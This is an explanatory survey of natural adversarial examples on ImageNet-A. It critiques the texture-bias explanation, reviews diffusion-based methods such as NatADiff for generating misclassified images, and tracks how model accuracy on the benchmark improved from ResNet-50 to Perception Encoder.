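More than 90% of the images didn't match the usual texture of their true class. Depending on the network, up to 60% matched the usual texture of the predicted class instead. Among images that matched only one of the two textures, more matched the predicted class than the true class in over 99% of the true classes. The only exception was the oystercatcher, which had just one such image. Hoak and colleagues conclude that natural adversarial examples are a consequence of texture bias.

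If over 90% of the images don't match the true class and at most 60% match only the predicted class, around 30% or more match neither class. For those images, the analysis doesn't identify a texture that would lead to the wrong label.

### Reading the texture from the answer

The larger difficulty is that the method uses only the network's confidences, which already contain the mistake, and not the photograph.

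If the photograph with 85% on "zebra" actually showed a plain shower curtain, and the network chose "zebra" because of dry grass behind the curtain, the method would still assign stripes to the image. It would then record that the texture matches the predicted class and not the true one, and the error would count as evidence for texture bias even though texture did not cause it. The result would be the same if the cause were fog or bad framing.

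Hoak and colleagues also define a class's usual texture from the images that the network assigned to that class, which strengthens this effect. On average, the validation images that ResNet-50 put in one class had only about 2.5 different textures, out of a possible 56. Nearly any image that the network labels a zebra will therefore get one of the few textures that go with "zebra".

The method can even find a different texture in the same photograph when it uses a different network. In Hoak and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 classified none of ImageNet-A correctly, and ConvNeXt, a newer network, classified 17% correctly. For many of the photographs in that 17%, the method would presumably find the true class's texture when it used ConvNeXt's confidences and a different texture when it used ResNet-50's. Hoak and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to know how a model interprets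 textures. That aim is reasonable, but the design can't establish that the photographs contain misleading textures.

The objection isn't resolved by the students' 61% either, because they judged ordinary validation images, and a ResNet-50 gets about three quarters of those right. When the network correctly labels a zebra, a method that infers "striped" from the label "zebra" will agree with anyone who looks at the picture. The test doesn't separate out the images that the network gets wrong, so it can't show whether the method also works on those.

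The figure of 90% isn't very surprising either. If the 56 textures were shared evenly among the classes, two unrelated classes would have the same usual texture about once in 56 times. A classifier that made random errors would then choose a class with a different usual texture from the true class in about 98% of those errors. Textures are not shared evenly, which lowers the real baseline, but the selection of ImageNet-A raises it. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided similar classes and capped common confusions, which removed many of the pairs most likely to share a texture.

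Two of Hoak and colleagues' other results are somewhat better evidence. First, their network classified more than 25,000 of the texture pictures, about 7%, with over 96% confidence, so a texture with no object can produce a near-certain answer. Second, the confidences for ImageNet-A images resembled the rows of TAVs more closely, on average, than those for ordinary images did. Wrong labels alone don't guarantee this closer resemblance. It suggests that when the network is wrong, it tends to choose classes that it also assigns to pure textures, such as "honeycomb". Textures may actually activate these classes, or the network may fall back on them whenever it doesn't recognise an object.

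A control could settle much of this. The simplest would apply the same measure to a network's errors on ordinary ImageNet images, using pairs of true and predicted classes like those in ImageNet-A. If 90% of those errors also mismatched the true class and 60% matched only the predicted one, the measure would be detecting errors in general. A stronger test would be to blur correctly classified photographs until the predicted label changes. Blurring adds no texture from another class, so any "misaligned texture" the measure then found would come from the error itself.

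A better approach would be to identify the textures independently. People could name the texture of each ImageNet-A image without knowing the model's prediction, or a separate network trained only on textures could do it.

Hoak and colleagues report none of these controls, and nobody else appears to have run them. They report that networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on validation images with the usual texture of the true class than on the others. They take this as evidence that texture drives classification, but this reasoning is circular in the same way, since a correct answer tends to produce the usual texture and a wrong one tends to produce another. If anything, the result suggests that ordinary errors would look much like those in ImageNet-A.

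### Training on stylised images

If texture were the main cause of the errors, a network that relied less on it should do much better on ImageNet-A. Geirhos and colleagues had already built a training set for such a network, using style transfer to repaint every ImageNet training image in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The outlines mostly survive, but the texture no longer helps predict the class. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

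Hendrycks and colleagues tested this kind of training on ImageNet-A. Their ordinary ResNet-50, newly trained and separate from the models used to filter the dataset, classified 2.17% of the images correctly. Style transfer added 0.13 percentage points, or about ten of the 7,500 images. Cropping by hand corrected the predictions of Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 on a quarter of the dataset.

Several other changes to ResNet-50's training raised its score by more, up to about five points, so it was not bound to score near zero even though the images were chosen to fool other ResNet-50s. A more serious problem is that training on stylised images can lower accuracy in general, which could hide a gain on images with misleading textures. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests, training on stylised images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on both stylised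 and ordinary images avoids most of this loss but gives the network a reason to keep using texture. Hendrycks and colleagues report neither which mixture they used nor how much the network's shape bias changed.

An image can also be hard to classify for more than one reason. If a lizard is small and half hidden, a network that ignores texture still has to recognise it, without a clue that might have helped. Hoak and colleagues cite a method that trains networks to use shape and texture together, and it did improve scores on ImageNet-A.

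Even with these reservations, the result counts against texture as the main explanation. Other work casts doubt on whether more shape bias means fewer errors. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training, which makes networks resist tiny perturbations, raised the shape score on cue-conflict images more than training designed to promote shape did. But an adversarially trained network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored only 1.68% on ImageNet-A, lower than the ordinary network. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (2024) examined three biases, including the one between texture and shape, and found that none correlated with performance across different kinds of test.

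### The "banana" that changed colour

At least one experiment has tested the role of colour directly. Hendrycks and colleagues recoloured the photograph that a classifier had confidently labelled "banana". This avoids the circularity of the texture measure, because they changed the photograph itself and left the shapes and the background alone.

The high confidence makes the demonstration more convincing, because almost any disturbance might have changed the answer if "banana" had barely beaten the true class. But this is a single illustrative photograph, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how many others they tried, so it shows that colour can cause a natural adversarial example but not how often this happens.

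Burgert and colleagues' greyscale test, in which the basic ResNet-50 kept 92.4% of its accuracy without colour, does not show that such cases are rare. The test measured the effect of removing colour as a clue, which differs from adding a misleading one, such as the yellow that fills a picture of a dragonfly. ImageNet-A also contains only images that survived a filter, so a cause of very few errors on ordinary photographs could account for many of the errors on these images.

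Recolouring is easy to automate, so someone could repeat the experiment on all 7,500 images. The experiment should also include correctly classified photographs, to measure how often recolouring changes a correct label. As with zooming, it would also need to compare the scores with those from another mild change, such as a small shift of the frame.

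## Generating images that combine two classes

Hendrycks and colleagues removed a misleading feature from a photograph when they recoloured the "banana". Image generators allow the reverse experiment, in which researchers generate a picture of one class, add features of another, and test classifiers on the result. If features of another class cause natural adversarial examples, adding them should lead classifiers that were not used to make the pictures to misclassify more of them, and the wrong answers should tend to be the class the added features came from.

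### Churches and towers

An early attempt came from Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers into an image while a second network learns to distinguish its output from real images. Similar lists give similar images. They also trained an inverter $I$, which estimates the list that would produce a given image. For an image $x$ and a classifier $f$, they looked for the nearest list that changes the prediction:

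$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

The adversarial example is $G(z^*)$. The simpler of the two search methods tries 5,000 random lists close to $I(x)$ and widens the search a little at a time until a prediction changes.

On small pictures of churches and towers, the search changed the classifier's prediction from "church" to "tower" by adding features of towers, such as a sharper roof, a narrower building or a tower in place of a tree. But the formula requires only that the prediction change, and a church given a narrow body and a sharp roof may now be a tower. The classifier was also only 71.3% accurate at choosing between the two classes. These pictures are therefore weak evidence about natural adversarial examples. It is also difficult for later methods to change an image enough to fool a classifier without changing its true class.

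### Diffusion models

Most later methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in increasing amounts:

$$x_t = \alpha(t)\,x_0 + \beta(t)\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\alpha(t)$ shrinks and $\beta(t)$ dominates, until almost nothing of the image remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time. Pan, Chen and colleagues explain in *IDATA* (2026) that the early steps determine the general content and the later ones the fine detail.

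The network can also take a text prompt $y$. The difference $v_y = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ measures how much the prompt changes the noise estimate, and multiplying it by a number above one makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, used diffusion models because earlier methods, based on GANs and similar generators, produced low-quality images. *SD-NAE* uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the embedding of the class name in the prompt until the classifier mislabels the generated image. Haque, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, report that SD-NAE's images drift away from their original class as the optimisation continues. Their own method reached a misclassification rate of 79%, but its second phase adds a small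 perturbation to the pixels, so its images are partly ordinary adversarial examples.

AdvDiff, a more direct approach, adds the classifier's gradient to each denoising step. Collins and colleagues found that the gradient hardly changes the image. The versions generated with and without it differ about as much as a photograph and its perturbed copy. The researchers suggest that the diffusion model keeps the image looking natural while the gradient pushes it to the nearest point that fools the classifier. Such points are usually imperceptibly close, so the image doesn't need to show any feature of the other class.

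### NatADiff

NatADiff, which Collins and colleagues first posted in May 2025 and later revised for a 2026 conference, tries to make the features appear. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. At each step the image moves in this direction, where $y$ is the true class and $\tilde{y}$ the adversarial class:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta(t)}\Big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\rho\, v_{y \cap \tilde{y}}\Big] + s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(\tilde{y} \mid x_t)$$

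The first term in the brackets is the ordinary noise estimate. The second pulls towards the prompt for the true class, such as "tiger". The third pulls towards a prompt naming both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger", and $v_{y \cap \tilde{y}}$ is the corresponding difference in the noise estimate. The blending strength $\mu$ sets the relative weight of the two prompts. Collins and colleagues set both $\omega$ and $\rho$ to 7.5 and $\mu$ to 0.2, which gives the true-class prompt a weight of 6 and the combined prompt a weight of 1.5.

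The last term follows the gradient of a classifier, here called the source model, towards the adversarial class. Ordinary classifiers have never trained on noisy images, so NatADiff first estimates the finished image from the current noisy one:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \beta(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)}{\alpha(t)}$$

NatADiff then makes cropped and flipped copies of the image, averages the source model's logits over them, and computes one gradient from the average. Averaging weakens perturbations that work only at exact pixel positions, because they tend to fail on shifted copies, while a visible feature such as a roll of toilet paper survives a crop or a flip. NatADiff then scales the gradient to length one and multiplies it by the strength $s$.

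Sampling counts down from step 1,000, and the classifier term stays off until step 700, so the two prompts determine the general content first. If the finished image doesn't fool the source model, the sampler starts again with a larger $s$, up to five attempts in all. The images are therefore partly selected by whether they fool the source model, as in ImageNet-A, but the other networks are not used in the selection.

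Collins and colleagues choose the adversarial class either at random or by similarity. To choose by similarity, they convert the class names to vectors with CLIP's text encoder and take the nearest name. Random selection might pair a tiger with toilet paper, while selection by similarity may pair two breeds of dog, which classifiers often confuse anyway. The printed formula minimizes cosine similarity, which would select the least similar name, but this is presumably a misprint because the description says the opposite.

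### Transfer to other networks

The published tests use nine networks, one of which is the source model. Collins and colleagues average the success rate over all nine, which flatters every attack because the source model's rate is close to 100%. Leaving it out gives the last column here, for attacks that use ResNet-50 as the source:

| Method | Starts from | All nine networks (%) | Other eight (%) |
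|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Photographs | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| PGD, a standard perturbation attack | Photographs | 17.6 | 7.3 |
| DiffAttack | Photographs | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| ACA | Photographs | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| AdvDiff, random target | Noise | 39.0 | 31.4 |
| NatADiff, random target | Noise | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| NatADiff, similar target | Noise | 68.2 | 64.3 |

DiffAttack and ACA are earlier methods that use a diffusion model to alter a photograph. PGD's images rarely fool networks other than the one they were made to attack, while NatADiff's images fool other networks more than half the time.

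However, the networks already get nearly all of the photographs right before any attack, while they may get many generated images wrong. Stable Diffusion might draw the wrong breed of dog, or give an ambiguous class name the wrong meaning. The published paper gives no error rate for unguided generated images, but an earlier version does. Without any attack, ResNet-50 got 26.9% of Stable Diffusion's images wrong, Inception-v3 29.7% and a large vision transformer 22.5%. Two adversarially trained networks got 28.4% and 29.4% wrong.

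These figures can be combined with the published ones, since the error rates for NatADiff in the two versions differ by less than one percentage point. This table gives the average share of wrong labels for the four networks other than ResNet-50 that appear in both versions:

| Generated images | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 27.5 |
| AdvDiff, random target | 31.4 |
| NatADiff, random target, no transformed copies | 42.8 |
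| NatADiff, random target, $\mu = 0$ | 47.3 |
| NatADiff, random target, $\mu = 0.2$ | 52.8 |
| NatADiff, random target, $\mu = 0.5$ | 66.0 |
| NatADiff, similar target, $\mu = 0.2$ | 61.4 |

So about half of the 52.8% would probably have been there without an attack. The remaining 25 points or so are still a large effect, much larger than AdvDiff's four points.

### Did the networks give the added class?

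The published results evidently count any wrong label as a success. The earlier version also reports how often each network gave the adversarial class itself, which is a better test of the explanation. When that class is chosen at random, a network is very unlikely to give it unless something in the image suggests it. The other networks gave the randomly chosen class on at most 0.1% of images with PGD and at most 0.3% with AdvDiff.

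Inception-v3 classified 18.7% of NatADiff's images as the target class, compared with 18.6% and 17.1% for the two adversarially trained networks and 6.6% for the vision transformer. This is probably the best evidence in either version that the added features cause the errors. Inception-v3's error rate was about 31 points higher than on the unguided images, and misclassifications as the target class would account for about 60% of that increase. The remaining extra errors went to other classes, so they may come from odd or damaged images.

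There is a less interesting reason why a network might name the adversarial class, which is that the picture shows it.

### Pictures of both classes, or of the wrong one

With random targets, raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the average success rate over all nine networks from 52.1% to 69.5%. But Collins and colleagues found that some images made with high values of $\mu$ were faulty. "Dual class" images contain objects of both classes, and in "flipped class" images the adversarial class has completely replaced the true one. A classifier that predicts the adversarial class is right about a flipped image and at least half right about a dual one, so some of the 69.5% are not errors. The amount of blending possible before images became faulty also varied between pairs of classes.

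They chose 0.2 because they saw neither problem at that value when they looked through the images. To check, they showed 22 people 60 randomly selected images made with ResNet-50 as the source, with both random and similar targets. Participants said whether each image contained the true class, the adversarial class or neither. They chose the true class in 91% of cases, the adversarial class in 7% and neither in 2%.

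Most of the images therefore keep their true class, which the church and tower pictures did not establish. However, the study covered only 148 classes that Collins and colleagues considered easy to recognise, while the success rates cover all 1,000. Stable Diffusion is probably less reliable on the classes they left out. The question also made the task easier by naming the true class, and it had no answer for "both", the case that matters most for dual images.

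The vision transformer named the random target on 6.6% of the images, about as often as people chose the adversarial class (7%), so it may have been right about those images. The comparison is rough, because the study mixed the two kinds of target and used easier classes, but the transformer's results provide little evidence of a shared shortcut. Inception-v3's 18.7% is well above what flipped images would explain.

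### How much the blending contributes

Blending at the chosen strength raised the average for the four networks by 5.5 points, from 47.3% to 52.8%. Averaging over transformed copies added 10 points. Since people chose the adversarial class in 7% of cases, the 5.5-point gain might come from images that people also see as that class. A second user study with images made without blending ($\mu = 0$) would show whether blending made such images more common.

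Images generated with $\mu = 0$ are a poor control, because they may also contain features of the adversarial class. When the classifier's gradient is computed on cropped and flipped copies, it can add visible features by itself, and Collins and colleagues report that these transformations make such features more common. Features of the other class may therefore contribute more than 5.5 points.

Keeping the blending and removing the classifier would be more informative. The closest test used $\mu = 0.2$ and different starting values of $s$, with 50 images for each value. At the lowest value, 20, the same four networks misclassified 35.5% of the images on average, only 8 points more than with no attack. At 200, they misclassified 59%. With so few images, the 8-point difference could easily be chance. If it is not, naming a second class in the prompt has a modest effect, and most of the increase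 depends on using a classifier to steer the image toward misclassification.

The wording of the combined prompt made little difference. Collins and colleagues tried eight versions, such as "next to" and "behind", with the classes in either order, and average success ranged from 54.7% to 62.4%. They generated only 150 images with each version, so some of that variation is probably noise.

A cleaner experiment would generate the images without using the classifier. From the same starting noise, one could generate a tiger alone, a tiger with some features of toilet paper, and a tiger with equally conspicuous features of a third class. People would remove any images in which a second object appeared. If classifiers labeled the second picture toilet paper far more often than the other two, the added features would be the only plausible cause. In their conference slides, Collins and colleagues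 themselves present the link as a hypothesis, expecting the blended features to correlate with the misleading cues in natural adversarial examples.

### Between the two classes

Collins and colleagues also plotted the generated images alongside real photographs of both classes, using features from the layer before ResNet-50's logits, which they reduced to two dimensions with UMAP and t-SNE. For 12 pairs of classes, the generated images clustered between the photographs of the true class and those of the adversarial class. The researchers take this as direct support for the claim that NatADiff steers images towards the intersection of the classes.

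The plots are weaker evidence than that, because ResNet-50 was also the source model. Its logits are weighted sums of these features, so an image can't get the adversarial label unless its features have moved towards that class. An image that still looks like a tiger will presumably keep some tiger features too. The features of a successful attack could therefore fall between the two classes even if a person could see no toilet paper in the picture. The two methods, especially t-SNE, also distort distances to fit the features into two dimensions. A better test would plot the features of a network that took no part in the attack. It would also include unguided generated images, since a separate cluster might only reflect the difference between generated and real pictures.

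### Are they like ImageNet-A?

Another claim is that NatADiff's images resemble real natural adversarial examples. The evidence is their FID from ImageNet-A, where a lower value means a closer match. If blending makes the images more like ImageNet-A, the FID should fall as $\mu$ rises. It was 78.9 at $\mu = 0$, fell to a low of 77.3 at 0.2, and rose to 80.1 at 0.5, so it hardly depended on blending.

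Other methods did as well without combining classes. DiffAttack scored 76.8 with the same source model, and ACA scored 77.9. NatADiff with similar targets scored 95.9, slightly worse than the unaltered photographs, which scored 94.7.

Collins and colleagues attribute the good scores of DiffAttack and ACA to the photographs these methods start from, which they describe as already close to ImageNet-A. That is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 94.7. DiffAttack also brought its images about 18 points closer to ImageNet-A than the photographs it started from.

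The earlier version reports a much larger improvement in FID, from 86.6 for unguided images to 53.8 for NatADiff with random targets. But AdvDiff barely changes what a picture looks like, and its images scored 70.2 there, so half of the improvement doesn't require any visible feature. Since FID relies on a network's features, fooling a network may be enough to bring images closer to ImageNet-A. The mix of classes also affects the score, because NatADiff's images cover all 1,000 classes and ImageNet-A covers only 200.

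### Results under defences

Some defences clean an image before classification. Collins and colleagues tested two of them against attacks made with ResNet-50. One averages the classifier's confidence over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies. The other, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and removes it again with a diffusion model, which should wash out a small perturbation. These are the success rates against ResNet-50 itself and on average over all nine networks:

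| Attack | Network | No defence (%) | Transformed copies (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 99.4 | 14.5 | 21.9 |
| PGD | Average of nine | 17.6 | 7.6 | 22.3 |
| NatADiff, random target | ResNet-50 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 56.3 |
| NatADiff, random target | Average of nine | 56.8 | 55.2 | 52.1 |
| NatADiff, similar target | ResNet-50 | 99.3 | 96.6 | 71.3 |
| NatADiff, similar target | Average of nine | 68.2 | 69.1 | 60.5 |

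Transformed copies stop PGD but not NatADiff. This is unsurprising because NatADiff trains its images against crops and flips. DiffPure damages images somewhat, which explains why PGD's average goes up. Collins and colleagues note that natural adversarial examples also get past such defences, and they take the results as further evidence that NatADiff's images resemble them.

The results show that many of the errors don't depend on a fragile perturbation. But an image would also survive both defences if Stable Diffusion had simply generated the wrong thing.

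With random targets, DiffPure lowered the error rate of ResNet-50, the source model, from 96.9% to 56.3%, about the same as Inception-v3's 56.6% under the same defence. Around 40 points of NatADiff's success against ResNet-50 therefore seem to come from fine detail that has little effect on other networks, much as in an ordinary perturbation attack. The errors that remain after cleaning could come from visible features.

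### Stronger targets and other data

NatADiff works less well with a stronger source model. With the large vision transformer as the source and random targets, the images had visible defects, which Collins and colleagues acknowledge inflated the success rate. They suggest that the transformer's boundaries between unrelated classes are more accurate, so few plausible images fall on the wrong side of them. If so, as classifiers improve, they should score higher on natural adversarial examples, and convincing examples that involve unrelated classes should become harder to make.

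They also tested the method on photographs of cat and dog breeds, generating five images per breed. With ResNet-50 as the source model and random target classes, 30.8% of the images fooled a larger ResNet and 27.6% fooled a vision transformer, compared with 17.3% and 19.5% for AdvDiff. With similar target classes, the rates rose to 37.3% and 35.7%. Even a random target in this dataset is another cat or dog, so the results provide little evidence about combining unrelated classes such as tigers and toilet paper.

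### Later generators

Much of the later work aims at attacks that are stronger, or that need less computation or less access to the classifier. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) gradually steers the sampler towards a chosen wrong class and also inserts visual information from a reference image, using a map of its most salient regions. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) needs only 3 to 20 denoising steps, while NatADiff uses 200 and takes about 103 seconds per image. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) needs only the classifier's final label, not its gradients or confidence scores.

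The main distinction in the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) is between methods that send gradients through the diffusion model and methods that use it only to generate images. Recent work of both kinds produces images that transfer without combining two named classes.

Pan and colleagues add some noise to a photograph, then use gradients to change only the low-frequency part of the model's internal representation, which carries the overall structure and not the fine detail. They argue that such changes transfer better because they depend less on the peculiarities of one network, and report higher success rates than DiffAttack and ACA. NatADiff's averaging over crops and flips also suppresses fine detail, so its images may transfer because the changes are coarse, whatever class they resemble. Coarseness probably doesn't fully explain why Inception-v3 predicted the random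 target classes so often, but it could account for many of the other errors.

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, use diffusion only to render. Their method works on a photograph in rounds:

1. A multimodal language model proposes three edits in words: a new background, a change of weather, and a change of material or colour. Its instructions rule out inserting another class or replacing the object.
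2. An image editor carries out each edit, and the classifier scores the results. The score is the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the confidence in the true class, so a positive score means an error.
3. The method combines edits as long as the score improves, and the language model uses the scores to propose better ones.
4. When the classifier makes an error, the language model checks that the object is still the same and the picture plausible. If not, the search continues, up to 100 queries to the classifier.

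This fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of the photographs, after about nine queries on average. Images made against each of three networks fooled ten others 49% to 54% of the time, depending on which of the three the search had used. That is close to NatADiff's 51.8% with random targets, though the networks differ and these images started from photographs that classifiers mostly get right.

The result fits the idea that backgrounds, textures and colours cause errors that many networks share, but it doesn't show that they do so by suggesting another class. A snowy background could lead a network to label a bus "snowplow", or it could just make the bus harder to recognise. Song, Go and Jung don't report whether the wrong labels were related to the edits, though their search must have produced thousands of pairs of edits and labels that could be used to check this.

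They also applied the successful edits, unchanged, to 21,500 other photographs of the same classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5% of the edited photographs when the edits had been found using Swin, a transformer. They don't report how often it misclassified the unedited photographs, but in Guo's tests a ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, so the edits may have roughly doubled its error rate. When the edits came from a version of the method without the guided search, the error rate was 33.4%. Part of the gap between the two versions comes from the scoring, which counts every photograph as a failed attack if the search found no successful edit for its class.

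Song, Go and Jung re-ran DiffAttack and ACA, and both transferred well again. DiffAttack's images, made using one source network, fooled ten others 74% of the time. Their paper cites NatADiff but does not test it, and there appears to be no independent replication of NatADiff's results.

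## What has raised scores on ImageNet-A

A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K, labels 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues used it as the baseline for their first attempts to raise the score. They hadn't used it to select the photographs, so its low score shows that the errors aren't peculiar to the weights of the two filtering networks. By 2025, the best vision models labeled more than 90% correctly. More varied training data probably explains much of the rise, but larger networks and higher-resolution inputs also helped, and some models may have been trained on the photographs.

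### Changing how ResNet-50 trains

Hendrycks and colleagues first changed only how they trained ResNet-50. Most of the methods they tried are forms of data augmentation, which alters the training images so that the network can't rely on their exact appearance.

| Method | What it does to the training images | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adds tiny perturbations chosen to cause errors | 1.68 |
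| Baseline | Nothing special | 2.17 |
| Style transfer | Replaces textures with those of paintings | 2.30 |
| AugMix | Blends several altered versions of one image | 3.8 |
| Cutout | Covers part of the image | 4.4 |
| Moment Exchange | Swaps feature statistics between two images | 5.5 |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 6.6 |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 7.3 |

Mixup takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$, usually of different classes, and a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It then trains the network on

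$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the labels, written as lists of probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a school bus mixed with a snowplow gives a picture of a bus with a faint snowplow over it, and the correct answer is 70% "school bus" and 30% "snowplow". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and divides the label according to area.

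Both methods therefore train the network on images that contain features of two classes. If such mixtures cause the errors in ImageNet-A, training on them should help, and the three methods that combine training images did score highest.

That is weak support for the blending account, because Cutout adds nothing from another class and still gained 2.2 points, compared with 5.1 for CutMix. CutMix could even strengthen a shortcut. If the pasted rectangle shows part of a bus and covers the plow, leaving only snow around it, the label still gives most of its weight to "snowplow", which trains the network to use the snow. On the other hand, a bus that fills a fifth of a CutMix picture accounts for 20% of the label. This encourages the network to detect small objects, which may explain part of the gain.

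Mixing only images of the same class would help distinguish these explanations, because the network would still see covered objects and odd surroundings but no second class. If its score dropped to about Cutout's level, that would mean the second class matters. Even if it does, CutMix corrects only about 385 of the 7,500 images.

### More data or a different network

Hendrycks and colleagues next trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, before training it on ImageNet-1K. Using ten times the data raised its score by 9 points, to 11.41%.

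After further training on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 images per class, the baseline got fewer than 2% of the remaining images right, and the true class was among its top five answers for less than 5% of them. Thirty images per class isn't many, but if one or two shortcuts per class caused most of the errors, that many counterexamples should have had some effect. The errors more likely have many causes, as one would expect in a dataset that allows no single confusion between classes to appear more than 15 times.

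Changing the architecture helped more. A deeper network, ResNet-152, scored 6.1%. Replacing its building blocks with those of Res2Net, which process features at several scales, raised the score to 22.4%. The small version of the vision transformer DeiT scored 19.0%, and the base version scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising way to improve robustness.

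The comparison between architectures isn't quite fair, because DeiT trains with heavy augmentation that includes Mixup. DeiT-small beat a Res2Net of similar size by 4.4 points, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that Mixup might explain the difference, since Mixup alone had raised ResNet-50's score by about as much. To remove this problem, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures with the same techniques in *Robust ART*. The top five on ImageNet-A were two Swin transformers and three convolutional networks, with a Swin first and a ResNeXt-101 second, so being a transformer is evidently not decisive.

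The data experiment may also have been too small to show how much extra training data can help. Fourteen million images is a small dataset by later standards, and ResNet-50 is a fairly small network that may not have benefited from many more.

### From 61% to 92.6%

The first really large jump came from a ResNeXt-101 that Facebook trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, using the users' tags as labels. It scored 61.0%. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, raised the record to 83.7% with far fewer images. (Li and colleagues mention the 3.5 billion images when they describe this line of work, but Noisy Student didn't use them.) Their method works in four steps:

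1. Train a network, the teacher, on ImageNet's labelled images.
2. Have the teacher label images from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million. JFT has labels of its own, but the method ignores them.
3. Train an equally large or larger network, the student, on both sets. During training, distort its input images and randomly switch off parts of the network, so that it has to reproduce the teacher's answers under harder conditions.
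4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

After discarding low-confidence images and limiting the number per class, Xie and colleagues had 81 million different JFT images. They repeated the procedure three times. The final network, EfficientNet-L2, scored 49.6% on ImageNet-A when trained on ImageNet alone and 83.7% with the whole method. Its score on ordinary ImageNet images rose by only 2.9 points.

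Most later records belong to models that learn from images and their captions, as CLIP does. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, compare their own model with several of these. The table adds the two earlier ones:

| Model | Year | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram tags | 2018 | 85.4 | 61.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 2019 | 88.4 | 83.7 |
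| BASIC | 2021 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| CoCa | 2022 | 86.3 | 90.2 |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 85.9 | 90.1 |
| EVA 18B+ | 2024 | 83.9 | 88.9 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 2025 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 2025 | 85.4 | 92.6 |

The last six scores are zero-shot, meaning the developers didn't train the final classifier on ImageNet's labelled images. Bolya and colleagues tested each model with two ways of fitting a photograph into a square input and reported the better result, which slightly favours every model. They also connected their encoder to a language model that answers questions about pictures, but tested that combination on other benchmarks.

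Large models have nearly saturated ImageNet-A. Perception Encoder gets about 555 images wrong, while Guo estimates that 5% to 16% of the labels are wrong, or 375 to 1,200 images. A lead of one or two points may therefore depend on how models handle faulty labels. Progress has also slowed, with a gain of only 2.4 points between 2022 and 2025. Small models still have room to improve, since the smallest Perception Encoder scores 62.4% and the comparable SigLIP 2 scores 55.0%.

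Progress has been slower on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ordinary ImageNet test set that nobody filtered against a classifier. Models lost far less accuracy on it to begin with, but BASIC scored 80.6% on it in 2021 and Perception Encoder scores 80.2%. Over the same period, the best scores on ImageNet-A rose by seven points. This fits Taori and colleagues' 2020 observation that later models quickly close the gap on a filtered test but progress slowly on unfiltered ones.

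### Effective robustness

A model can do better on ImageNet-A because it is a better classifier in general, or because it copes unusually well with this kind of image. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary images and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the harder set. The function $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy on the harder set for a given $\text{acc}_1$. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line to the results of 78 standard models. For ImageNet-A they needed two lines, which meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

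In their example, one model scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on the harder set, while another scores 90% and 76%. Suppose standard models with the same ordinary accuracies typically score 68% and 80% on the harder set (these two figures are invented). The first model then has an effective robustness of $75 - 68 = 7$ points, and the second has $76 - 80 = -4$. The second model scores higher on both tests, but its accuracy drops more on the harder set than that of a typical model with the same ordinary accuracy.

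The measure $\rho$ can also overstate a method's benefit, because a method could raise it by making a model worse on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ when a method is added to a particular model. For Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50, relative robustness is 5.1 points with CutMix and −0.5 points with adversarial training.

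By this standard, newer models are much more robust on ImageNet-A. ResNet-152 gets 77.8% on ImageNet and 6.1% on ImageNet-A, while the smallest Perception Encoder gets 78.4% and 62.4%. If ResNet-152's ImageNet-A score is roughly typical of standard models with that ImageNet accuracy, the encoder's effective robustness is about 56 points.

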